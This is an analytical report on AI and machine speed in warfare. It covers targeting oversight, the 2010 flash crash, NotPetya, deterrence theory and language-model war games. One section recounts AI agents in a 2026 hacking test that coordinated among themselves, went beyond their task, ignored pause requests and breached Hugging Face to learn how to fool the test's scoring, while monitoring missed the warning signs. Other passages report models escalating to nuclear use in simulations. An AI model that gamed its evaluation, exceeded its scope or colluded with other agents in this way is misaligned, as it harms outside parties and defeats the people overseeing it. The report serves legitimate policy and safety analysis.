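Eight months before Epic Fury, the United States attacked Iran very differently in Operation Midnight Hammer. On the night of 21 June 2025, seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 heavy bombs on the nuclear sites at Fordow and Natanz in about 25 minutes, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at a third site, Isfahan. RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary by Burak Oktenli that does not represent the institute's view, presents the raid as the better model of command for warfare with fast machines.

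Oktenli's argument is about when people use their judgement. Planners had spent years studying the sites, testing the bomb and working out how many each target needed. The pilots carried out decisions that others had made without time pressure. In Epic Fury, he thinks, commanders compressed that work until no step required anyone to check whether old data was still accurate. He wants NATO to require people to settle the authority to use force, and check the data behind it, at a point that others can inspect before an operation begins.

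In a coalition, a national commander can usually show a "red card", refusing to take part in a strike that breaks his or her country's rules. Doing so takes time, because the commander must first review the target, the intelligence and the legal basis. If a shared system goes from proposal to launch in seconds, commanders cannot exercise their right to refuse.

Oktenli says Midnight Hammer was not pre-delegation in the strict sense, because the bomber crews were following a script, but he groups the two together because people do the hard thinking beforehand in both. The difference matters for automated weapons because a script names the target, while pre-delegated authority describes a class of targets and leaves the system to decide what belongs to it. That description can be wrong even when people write it in advance and without time pressure, as they did with the Patriot's broad definition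 of an anti-radiation missile, which led to the deaths of two airmen.

Oktenli answers two objections. The first is that a few nuclear sites, watched for years, are easier to strike correctly than thousands of hastily assembled targets. He accepts this but replies that the Minab site was not hard to find, and that the failure occurred because nobody had to check the data. The second is that armed forces cannot script most combat. He agrees, and asks only that someone be required to confirm the data at some point, whatever the pace.

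His argument is weaker where he claims that compressing the cycle "to seconds" removed the chance to check. Minab was also a fixed target, and planners had put it on the list before the war began. Its file had been wrong for years, when nobody was under time pressure. The evidence supports requiring a check more strongly than it supports slowing the operation. A simple version would be an expiry date for images. If the newest image of a site were more than, say, 90 days old, the system would not send the site forward until a named officer had looked at a new one. At Minab, that rule would have either blocked the strike or required an officer to look at an image showing a playground.

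Some judgements cannot be made so far ahead, because a strike that would be wise on Monday may wreck a ceasefire on Thursday. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British practice, in which a legal adviser asks whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser asks whether it is wise. Summers thinks Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, and urges them to agree now on which judgements must stay with people. Commanders could combine his proposal with Oktenli's by checking the facts about a target in advance and leaving the decision about the strike's political effects until shortly before it takes place.

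The outcome of Midnight Hammer also does not prove that scripting gives control of a war. Iran responded by firing 14 missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire between Iran and Israel took effect on 24 June. It lasted until the United States and Israel attacked again the following February. The raid's narrow aim and both governments' restraint afterward may explain the quick ending better than the mission's design does.

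### What the Pentagon's rules cover

Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on autonomous weapons, is well known for the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it also sets more specific requirements. The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. If such a weapon cannot complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask a person before continuing. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this approval some supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against attacks too fast for people to handle.

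None of this would have stopped the strike on Minab. Maven proposes targets but does not fire at them, and a Tomahawk launched at coordinates a person has approved is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition. The whole chain could have complied with the directive, which covers control over a weapon after someone has activated it. The problem at Minab was the information people had when they chose the target.

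Trump's 90-day period for updating the directive ended on 3 September. Later that month, Arab News was still quoting the phrase about human judgement, and described the rule as stopping short of requiring real-time human control. The definition of autonomous weapons is also in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions while keeping their basic structure.

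The Pentagon's targeting doctrine may change practice more. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision approved in April 2026 without public announcement. The revised doctrine describes a future move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which in this report's terms moves people from in the loop to on the loop. It also states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This can be true now even if the doctrine's possible future comes about, but Cooper's assurance about final decisions would be harder to repeat under the system described there.

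### Records that would settle the dispute

Much of the argument about Iran is about facts that the Pentagon could check. Modern targeting software normally logs what users do, so many of the necessary records probably exist:

- **The age of each target file.** The date on which staff first listed each of the 13,000 targets, and the date of the last image anyone examined, would show how much work they had done before the war and how much of it was stale.
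- **The time spent on each review.** Logs of when an officer opened a file and approved it would separate ten-minute reviews from ten-second ones. They would also show whether reviews got shorter on the busiest days.
- **Rejections.** If reviewers turned down 80 of every 1,000 targets that Maven recommended, they were exercising some judgement. A figure near zero would be ambiguous, since it could mean a clean list or a rubber stamp.
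- **The Minab file.** The entry as Maven displayed it, with its rank and any warnings, would show what the software contributed and what the person who approved the strike could have known.
- **Results from earlier campaigns.** Error rates from air wars before Maven would show whether AI made mistakes more common or only allowed the same proportion of mistakes to happen sooner.

An exercise could resolve the ambiguity about rejections. The Pentagon could plant 50 outdated entries among 1,000 old targets and give the list to two groups of officers, one with Maven and one without. If officers using Maven caught 20 of the planted errors and the others caught 40, that would be strong evidence of automation bias among the people who make these decisions. If the software's new checking feature led the Maven group to catch more errors than the other group, that would be a good reason to use the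 feature.

Congress may force the Pentagon to disclose part of this. The House's draft defence bill would require it to give the Minab report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it, The Straits Times reports. The report would help to explain one strike, but investigators examined that strike because it had killed children. The logs for the other targets would show more about how Centcom's officers normally reviewed a recommendation when nothing appeared to be wrong.

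## Whether automated systems run away when they interact

There has been no war between two equally fast forces to study, so the nearest evidence comes from outside the battlefield: a stock-market crash in 2010, a piece of malware in 2017 and an attack by AI agents on a company in 2026. In all three, automated systems did damage beyond what anyone had ordered. A flash war also requires that opposing systems provoke each other and that neither owner can halt the exchange alone.

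### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large American mutual fund group set out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The fund used a program that was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

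The official account is the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the American regulators of futures and of shares. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote it at length and add their own study of every E-mini trade that day. The afternoon went as follows:

- **2:32 p.m.** The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, take up much of the supply at first. Other traders buy E-minis and sell shares, which passes the pressure on to the stock market.
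- **2:41 to 2:45.** The E-mini falls by more than 5 per cent.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27.** High-frequency traders exchange more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their combined holdings.
- **2:45:28.** Buyers' standing orders have shrunk to under 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds.
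- **2:45:33.** Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs.
- **3:08.** The E-mini is almost back where it was before the drop.

The important interaction was between the fund's program and the fast traders. The program sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume, so if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 20,000, it would sell 1,800, although no new buyer had arrived. The fund had presumably chosen the 9 per cent rule to avoid swamping the market, but the rule increased sales whenever volume rose, even if the market could not absorb more.

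The crash could happen without any software malfunctioning. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their trading pattern of the previous three days as prices fell. These traders and the other short-term traders in the study together never held more than 6,000 contracts, 8 per cent of what the fund wanted to sell. In a 2014 version of the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that the high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by getting their trades in ahead of slower participants.

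The fund's order was not the whole cause either. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a commissioner of the futures regulator, Chilton (2010) says "there was no one culprit" and points to bad economic news from Europe that had made traders nervous all day. The US Justice Department later prosecuted a British trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would react to demand or supply that did not exist. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though how much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. In war, an enemy could similarly feed false signals to automated systems.

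### How a five-second pause stopped it

The pause came from a circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the E-mini market. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Before carrying out trades, the exchange's computer checks whether a chain of these orders would move the price outside a set range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way, or roughly half a per cent.

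If it would, the computer stops matching buyers with sellers. Traders can still send, change or withdraw orders during the pause. The exchange then reopens as it does each morning, with an auction that sets a single price from all the orders that have built up.

Five seconds is too short for most people to understand what has happened and decide what to do. The pause probably worked because buy orders could accumulate while selling had no effect, and because every program had to restart from a fresh price. A brake on fast machines may therefore not need a person to operate it, as long as it acts on all of them at once.

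Other circuit breakers do give people time. Under thresholds that American regulators approved after the crash, share trading across the country normally stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 7 per cent threshold halted the market four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

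A circuit breaker works only if every party has to trade through the same venue. All E-mini trading ran on the CME's platform, so nobody could trade once its computer stopped matching orders. Stopping put no trader at a disadvantage, because every competitor stopped at the same moment. Shares trade on many exchanges, which the five-second pause did not cover, and some shares kept falling after the E-mini had turned. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled such trades.

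Two armies have no platform of this kind between them, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. When share prices fall, they also attract buyers looking for a profit, whose purchases help end the fall, whereas a weakened fleet is more likely to attract another attack.

The crash does support the flash-war argument in two ways. Programs with different owners together caused a collapse that none of them had chosen, and the disruption spread through links between markets, reaching other trading venues within minutes by Chilton's account. Heather Roff feared the same pattern in networks of weapons along a border.

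But the programs responded to prices and volumes, and were not trying to punish or disarm each other. In the model of hostile replies, the outcome depends on how strongly each side responds to the last attack, which cannot be measured from a market crash. The fund could also have switched off its own program at any point in the 13 minutes before the pause. That would have removed the largest seller, although by then the fall might have continued without it.

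### NotPetya, an attack without a reply

On 27 June 2017 a destructive program, later called NotPetya, spread through companies and government offices in Ukraine. The attackers had hidden it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, which locks files so that attackers can demand payment, but paying did not restore the files. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility.

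Once inside a network, NotPetya moved from one computer to the next without further orders. Andy Greenberg of *Wired* magazine reported in 2018 that it brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds. It spread abroad through the internal networks of multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and hit Rosneft, Russia's state-controlled oil company. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

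The attackers chose when to start the attack, but they apparently had no way to slow or stop it afterward. The damage at Rosneft suggests that they did not select every victim, though they may not have cared how far the program spread.

NotPetya spread out of control without an opposing machine because it copied itself, whereas an exchange of fire needs replies to grow. If the number of infected computers doubles every minute, one becomes 1,024 in ten minutes, and retaliating against the attacker does not slow the spread. Victims could only disconnect their machines before the program reached them. Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, said in January 2018 that the company had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days.

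Like the Patriot accidents, NotPetya was therefore a case of a side losing control of its own weapon, though on a far larger scale. A built-in expiry date might have contained it.

Governments responded at an ordinary pace. Britain and the United States took almost eight months to publicly blame Russia, and American sanctions followed in March 2018. Although a state had damaged businesses across the world within hours, no governments entered a rapid exchange.

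That restraint depended partly on the victims' software having no authority to strike back. Each infected computer was attacking its neighbours, so a program that retaliated against the apparent source would usually have hit another victim. Maersk's computers might have attacked a customer's, and the customer's might have struck back. NotPetya spread fast and widely enough for a flash war, but nobody had installed rules for automatic retaliation.

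### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, tested how well some of its models could attack computer systems. It gave hacking exercises to tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, and the test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and some of those were impossible.

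Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat and discovered one another in the process. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they did next. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, worked with a member of another group, Redwood Research, and found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its internal systems and data.

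The attack was based on a wrong guess about how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scoring software made no such check, and the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier. Armies would also have to guess at rules in software they cannot inspect, and this episode shows that a wrong guess can lead a group of machines to launch an unnecessary attack.

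The agents took what OpenAI describes as "dangerous actions that no human directed", but people had set the impossible tasks, removed the safeguards and given some agents enough computing time to run for days. OpenAI calls the result an outlier and says that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings of its public product. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible. It is less reassuring about a military cyber unit, which would have its own reasons to remove such limits.

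### What the agents did to one another

Unlike in the NotPetya case, the automated systems here did respond to one another, but as partners. Agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and gave each other assignments. One hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, until another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI says one cause of the incident was that agents adopted other agents' goals. A drone swarm whose members adopt one another's goals could likewise depart from its orders without any contact with an enemy.

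The agents even improvised a way to pause one another, posting words such as "HOLD" and "STOP" on their message board. In one case, others waited while an agent prepared its next step. But unlike the CME's computer, the board could not force anyone to stop, and OpenAI quotes a complaint that some agents had ignored requests to pause.

The defender used AI too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm and that AI analysis of the attack log took hours instead of days. The company closed the security holes and replaced the stolen credentials. It did not counterattack, and at that point it did not know who the attacker was.

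The attack went on so long less because of its speed than because nobody at OpenAI understood what was happening. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds over four and a half days. Most of them failed (Fortune, 2026). A person who understood the attack could have intervened at almost any point.

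The warning signs began before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

- **27 June.** A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same test. Staff trace it to the agents and their message board, but advise that the run need not stop.
- **5 July.** After an outage, security staff take the affected system offline and fix the faults they know of. Testing resumes two days later.
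- **11 to 13 July.** Agents break into Hugging Face. METR found that many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, after which the attack wound down. It could not establish why they ended.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing its source.
- **19 July.** An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation, and the company begins stopping the tests.
- **20 July.** OpenAI connects its agents with the attack. It says so publicly the next day.
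- **25 July.** OpenAI stops all use and training of the model that did most of the damage.

OpenAI could switch its agents off at any time, but an off-switch works only if someone realises it is needed. On 27 June its staff were fully on the loop, with an alert in front of them and time to think, and they let the test continue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that the company did not know of the breach until a week after it happened. The Amazon booksellers had the same problem when they missed a runaway price for weeks.

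The volume of messages made that harder. Reading all 70,000 at ten seconds each would take one person almost five working weeks. A supervisor could have seen that something was wrong from only a few of them, but would probably have needed software to find those few. METR itself used AI models to read most of the material, including one that had taken part in the attack, and warns that it may have missed errors. Its figures for the number of agents are therefore approximate, and its account of their motives is less certain than the dates.

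It took nine days after the break-in to find its source, and that delay might be the most important lesson for relations between states. In that time, a government that already suspected a rival could easily have blamed it, though diplomats would also have had time to ask questions. Schneier, an American security expert, thinks the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had been Chinese. The agents had also worked through other companies' systems, so an automatic counterattack on the apparent source could have hit a bystander.

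### How much of the flash-war mechanism has happened

| | Flash crash, 2010 | NotPetya, 2017 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who started it** | A fund, with a sell order it did not mean to cause a crash | A state, deliberately, according to Britain and the United States | Agents under test, without an order from any person |
| **Whether systems answered one another** | Yes, as traders reacting to prices and volumes | No, it spread by copying itself | Yes, as partners on one side |
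| **Who could stop it** | The exchange, for the E-mini; any trader, for its own program | Nobody as a whole; victims could disconnect their own machines | OpenAI, once it knew |
| **How long that took** | About 13 minutes from the first sale to the pause | No general halt; Maersk needed ten days to rebuild | 11 days from the agents' first messages to the first stopped tests |

Several parts of the mechanism are real. The crash showed that programs can drive one another to a result none of their owners wanted, even when each works as designed. All three events spread through connections built for ordinary purposes, such as trading between markets or linking a company's offices. In each case, the people responsible acted late or had no way to act.

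Nobody has observed hostile escalation between automated systems. In none of these events did one side's machines attack, the other side's strike back, and the first side's respond to the counterattack. So nobody has measured how strongly real systems would respond to each other, and there is no evidence on whether their responses would grow or die away. Nor has anyone seen a government stop its own machines and then find the enemy's still fighting, which is the step that would turn a fast accident into a runaway conflict.

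This gap does not show that the danger is small, because few armed forces have had autonomous weapons close to a rival's similar weapons during a crisis, and a flash war has had few chances to occur. But anyone who cites the flash crash as proof still relies on theory for the hardest part of the argument.

### A test between rival systems

Researchers could test without a war whether separately programmed systems would escalate a false alarm into a fight. The Naval Postgraduate School's mock battles between drone swarms came close to such a test, but both teams ran the same software and the fight was arranged in advance. A better experiment would use two teams, perhaps from rival manufacturers or allied countries, each writing software to protect a patrol without seeing the other's code. Their drones would fly near each other with simulated weapons and orders to avoid a fight if possible.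 The organisers would then feed one side a false alarm, such as a flash that looks like a launch.

They would need to run the same encounter with human crews on both sides, with software on one side, and with software on both, and record:

- how often the false alarm led to a shot;
- whether each reply was stronger or weaker than the last;
- whether the fight ended if one commander, at a moment chosen at random, ordered a halt.

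The comparison with human crews matters because people also misread alarms. The case for flash war would be much weaker if two automated patrols started no more fights than two crewed ones, and if those fights usually ended when one side halted. If fights were more common between automated patrols and continued after one side had stopped, that would be the first observation of the whole mechanism.

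The test would need many runs. If 300 false alarms pass without a shot, the organisers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 per cent. But two forces with 1,000 false alarms a year could still fight up to ten times a year. 30,000 runs without a shot would lower that maximum to about one fight in ten years. Only simulation could supply that many runs, with live flights to check that the simulated drones behave like real ones.

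A version for computer networks would be cheaper because it needs no aircraft, but the organisers would have to isolate it better than OpenAI isolated its test. In either version, a finding that the systems did not run away would apply only to the programs that took part.

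## Whether machine speed weakens deterrence

A government in full control of its own machines may still start a war because it fears what a rival's machines could do. Deterrence is supposed to prevent this by making each side expect to lose more from attacking than it would gain, usually through the threat of punishment. The threat has to come with a promise to hold back if the other side does, since a government that expects to suffer either way has no reason for restraint. If fast weapons let a rival win within an hour, its promise to hold back becomes harder to believe.

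### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped thinking about nuclear strategy, described the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

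Suppose, with invented numbers, that war costs a government 20 if it strikes first and 60 if its rival does, and that peace costs nothing. If *p* is the chance that the rival will attack, waiting costs 60*p* on average, while striking first costs 20 for certain. Attacking is the cheaper choice once *p* passes one third. In general, the threshold is

cost of striking first ÷ cost of being struck first.

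| Situation | Cost of striking first | Cost of being struck first | Attacking is cheaper if the chance of being struck exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 60 | One third |
| Machine speed makes it worse to be second | 20 | 100 | One fifth |
| Better warning and protected forces | 20 | 30 | Two thirds |
| Protected forces also make retaliation certain | 30 | 30 | Never cheaper |

The last row is close to Schelling's condition for a stable nuclear balance, which Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) quote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* He wrote that the balance is stable only if a first strike by either side would leave the other able to strike back. A government then gains no protection by attacking first, however frightened it is.

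A lower threshold can cause a war between governments whose aims have not changed. Suppose A's leaders put the chance that B will attack out of ambition at 15 per cent, and the chance that B will attack out of fear at another 10. The total of 25 per cent is below A's threshold of one third, so A waits. Then both countries buy weapons that can wreck an opponent's forces in minutes, and the loss from being second rises to 100. This lowers A's threshold to one fifth, so A attacks. B's leaders can also work out that A's threshold has dropped, which gives them more reason to fear A, and A in turn has more reason to fear B.

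Governments do not decide on war by comparing averages, and they may hold back in the hope that a crisis will pass. In a 1995 article that Horowitz and colleagues cite, the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that pre-emptive wars "almost never happen". The model is less useful for predicting an attack than for showing which changes make one more tempting.

### The fear of losing quickly

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues see several ways automation could lower the threshold. The opponent of a faster, automated force might fear losing quickly, or falling so far behind that it could not tell it was about to lose. Horowitz examined how such speed affects deterrence in another article that year, *When Speed Kills*.

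A government with this fear might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders launch without approval, automate part of the launch process or plan to strike first. It would take these steps to protect itself, but a rival could easily read them as preparations for an attack, which would raise the rival's *p*.

The danger is greatest when a fast conventional army is about to defeat a nuclear-armed country. The losing country may threaten to use nuclear weapons, or use them, to stop the war on better terms. Horowitz and colleagues mention that Russian strategists have compared the possible battlefield effect of robotic systems with that of nuclear weapons, and that Pakistan has indicated it might use limited nuclear strikes to end a conventional war it was losing. This limits the argument that the faster side controls a war, because the more completely it controls the conventional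 fighting, the more reason a nuclear-armed opponent has to escalate to nuclear weapons.

Automation could also have the opposite effect. Much of the technology comes from commercial companies and spreads quickly, so weaker states may be able to buy better conventional defences. A country that expects to hold its border without nuclear weapons has less reason to threaten to use them.

Governments may also worry that AI will find their hidden weapons. Some analysts expect it to track mobile missile launchers and submarines well enough to make a disarming first strike possible. Horowitz and colleagues doubt this, especially at sea. Cheap underwater drones have short-range sensors and limited batteries, radio works badly under water, and an attacker would have to find and hit every submarine at almost the same moment. Even a small error rate matters, because one surviving missile could destroy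 a city. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers, five would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 0.6 per cent.

If a government's leaders believe that a rival can find all their missiles, they may raise alert levels or delegate authority to launch, even if that belief is wrong.

### How automation can buy time

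Automation can also reduce the pressure on leaders to act quickly. Software that sorts satellite images, drone video and radio traffic can show them sooner what a rival is doing, and may reassure them that nobody is preparing a surprise attack. Communications networks that repair themselves after jamming make it more likely that an order to retaliate will get through. In the threshold model, better information lowers *p* when the rival is not planning to attack, and a more robust command system reduces the loss from being struck first.

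After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime, and American missiles were reportedly aimed at the middle of the ocean instead. Each side could allegedly retarget its whole arsenal in 10 seconds. Horowitz and colleagues think this speed helped make leaders comfortable with the arrangement, because they lost almost no readiness by giving up the wartime targets. But the same automation was also dangerous. Russian missiles reportedly returned to their wartime targets if they launched without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still have hit an American city.

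Warning software can increase fear as well as reduce it. In the years before 1983, the KGB ran a computer program called VRYAN, which compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to show Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that fitted their leaders' belief that the United States was seeking the ability to win a nuclear war. The program turned those reports into alarming numbers that reinforced the belief, and more time to decide would not have corrected the data. In autumn 1983, Moscow allegedly put forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

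How sensitive a country makes its warning system also depends on which mistake it fears more. Horowitz and colleagues report that American officials worry most about false alarms, whereas Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, because they doubt that their forces would survive it. A system set to catch every attack will raise more false alarms, and if its owner also feels pressed to respond at once, the software provides no extra time to decide.

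One side can also lose the time it gains when the other side speeds up. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and analysts need 20 to confirm the warning, which leaves leaders 10 minutes to decide. Software that confirms the warning in five minutes gives them 25. If the rival then deploys a missile that arrives in 12 minutes, they have seven, three fewer than before either change. Horowitz and colleagues write in a footnote that using automation to act faster may help when one country does it and do harm when both do.

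Whether machine speed weakens deterrence therefore depends largely on which jobs armed forces automate. Software that handles surveillance, checking and communication gives a state's leaders more time to decide, whereas software that carries out strikes shortens the time its opponent has. It is hard to base policy on this distinction because governments cannot acquire the first kind alone. Surveillance that shows one state that a rival's missile launchers are idle also shows it where to aim, so the rival may find it hard to regard even the sensors as harmless.

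### Automatic retaliation

One way to make a threat believable is to make it impossible to withdraw. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it, because only the other driver can still swerve. A state could try the same thing by programming its forces to retaliate automatically. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

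Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation resides in software, so a state may be unable to prove to an adversary that it has given up control over its response. It would then be like a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but cannot show it to the other driver. The state would lose the ability to back down without making its threat more credible.

Even when a rival believes the threat, the extra credibility may add little to deterrence. Suppose an attacker would gain 100 from a successful attack and lose 1,000 from retaliation. It should expect a net loss if the chance of retaliation is above 10 per cent. A country whose leaders would retaliate nine times out of ten is already far above that threshold, so making retaliation certain adds almost nothing to deterrence.

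Automating retaliation may add a great deal to the risk of accidents. If the warning system reports an attack that is not happening once every ten years, and officers catch 99 of every 100 such errors, a false alarm leads to a launch about once in a thousand years. Without the officers, it leads to one every ten years. Automation is more attractive to a country that expects an enemy to kill its leaders before they can give an order. If its chance of retaliating is only 5 per cent, automation could raise that past the 10 per cent it needs to deter an attack. This fits the expectation in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that the states least sure of their ability to strike back will accept the most risk from automation.

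Automatic retaliation would remove the human judgment that Stanislav Petrov exercised in 1983, when he doubted a computer's warning of a missile attack. The computer reported the attack with the "highest" confidence, and a red screen flashed the words for a launch and a missile strike. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the warning would have been easier to question if the display had reported only the flash that the satellite measured. Software authorized to launch on that warning would not have waited for ground radar data unless someone had programmed it to.

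A system that retaliates only after nuclear weapons have exploded carries less of this risk. The Soviet Union apparently built one called Perimeter, although former officials disagree about how automatic it was and some say that it never entered service. According to the fullest accounts, it worked like this:

1. Leaders switch it on in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, radiation, shock and pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
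3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff.
4. If no order to halt arrives within a set period, between about 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch passes to duty officers in a bunker.
5. Those officers decide whether to send up rockets that broadcast launch codes to the missile silos.

Petrov's false alarm would not have met the second condition, because nothing had exploded. Perimeter was also secret, which would have made no sense if it had been meant to frighten Washington. Former Soviet officers said it was meant to calm their own leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after his death could wait to see whether an uncertain warning was real. In the threshold model, Perimeter has this effect because it reduces the loss from being struck first. Automation gave leaders more time here because the system required proof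 of an attack and left the last decision to people.

### War games with people and with older models

RAND, an American research institute, tested some of these ideas in a game with human players, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players changed how much autonomy their imaginary forces had in order to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines led to unintended escalation. Such games depend on what their designers assume the machines would do, so this one is better evidence that people may use autonomy to make threats than of how real weapons would behave.

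Two studies from 2024 had language models make the decisions, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations and found that most of them escalated, suddenly and in no reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis scenario with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario.

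Both studies used models several generations behind today's, so they are mainly of historical interest. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with human experts remains valuable, because neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people face the same choices as the models.

### What deadlines did to newer models

Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had three newer models lead two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games: six between each pair of models, and one in which each model faced a copy of itself. Each turn went as follows:

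1. Each model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move.
2. Each declares an intention and then chooses an action, which need not match.
3. The program reveals both actions at once and moves "territory" towards the side that acted more forcefully.
4. If one side's lead reaches five points, it wins outright.

The models chose from 30 actions, described in words, that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Internally, the program assigned each action a number: 175 for moving nuclear weapons forward, 450 for a single tactical nuclear strike, 850 for a threat against major cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

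Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Only the last two rows of the table include games between copies of the same model.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, games won | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2, games won | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, games won | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
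| GPT-5.2, median of its highest action in each game | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2, games in which it used nuclear weapons | 17 per cent | 100 per cent |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint, acted accordingly and lost. When a game had a deadline, it often behaved the same way until the last few turns and then escalated sharply. In one 12-turn game, Claude was worse off for having learned from GPT-5.2's past behaviour. Claude held a large lead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weak resolve, but GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

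The result is striking, but it is limited evidence about machine speed because the deadlines capped the number of turns, and a model had as long to reason on turn 12 as on turn 1. Payne tested what happens when a losing side has no next turn. This resembles the fear of running out of time, but it is different from having only seconds to think.

Payne acknowledges that the scenarios differed in their stories as well as their deadlines. In one, the models were told that the side striking first would probably survive, that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required nuclear action. Those instructions set *p* and the loss from being second about as high as they can go, so a model that attacked was following them. The competition for mineral deposits is a fairer case, since its prompt mentioned neither national survival nor nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons in both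 of its games there and won both. That suggests the deadline mattered, although the prompt also stated that the winner would take everything.

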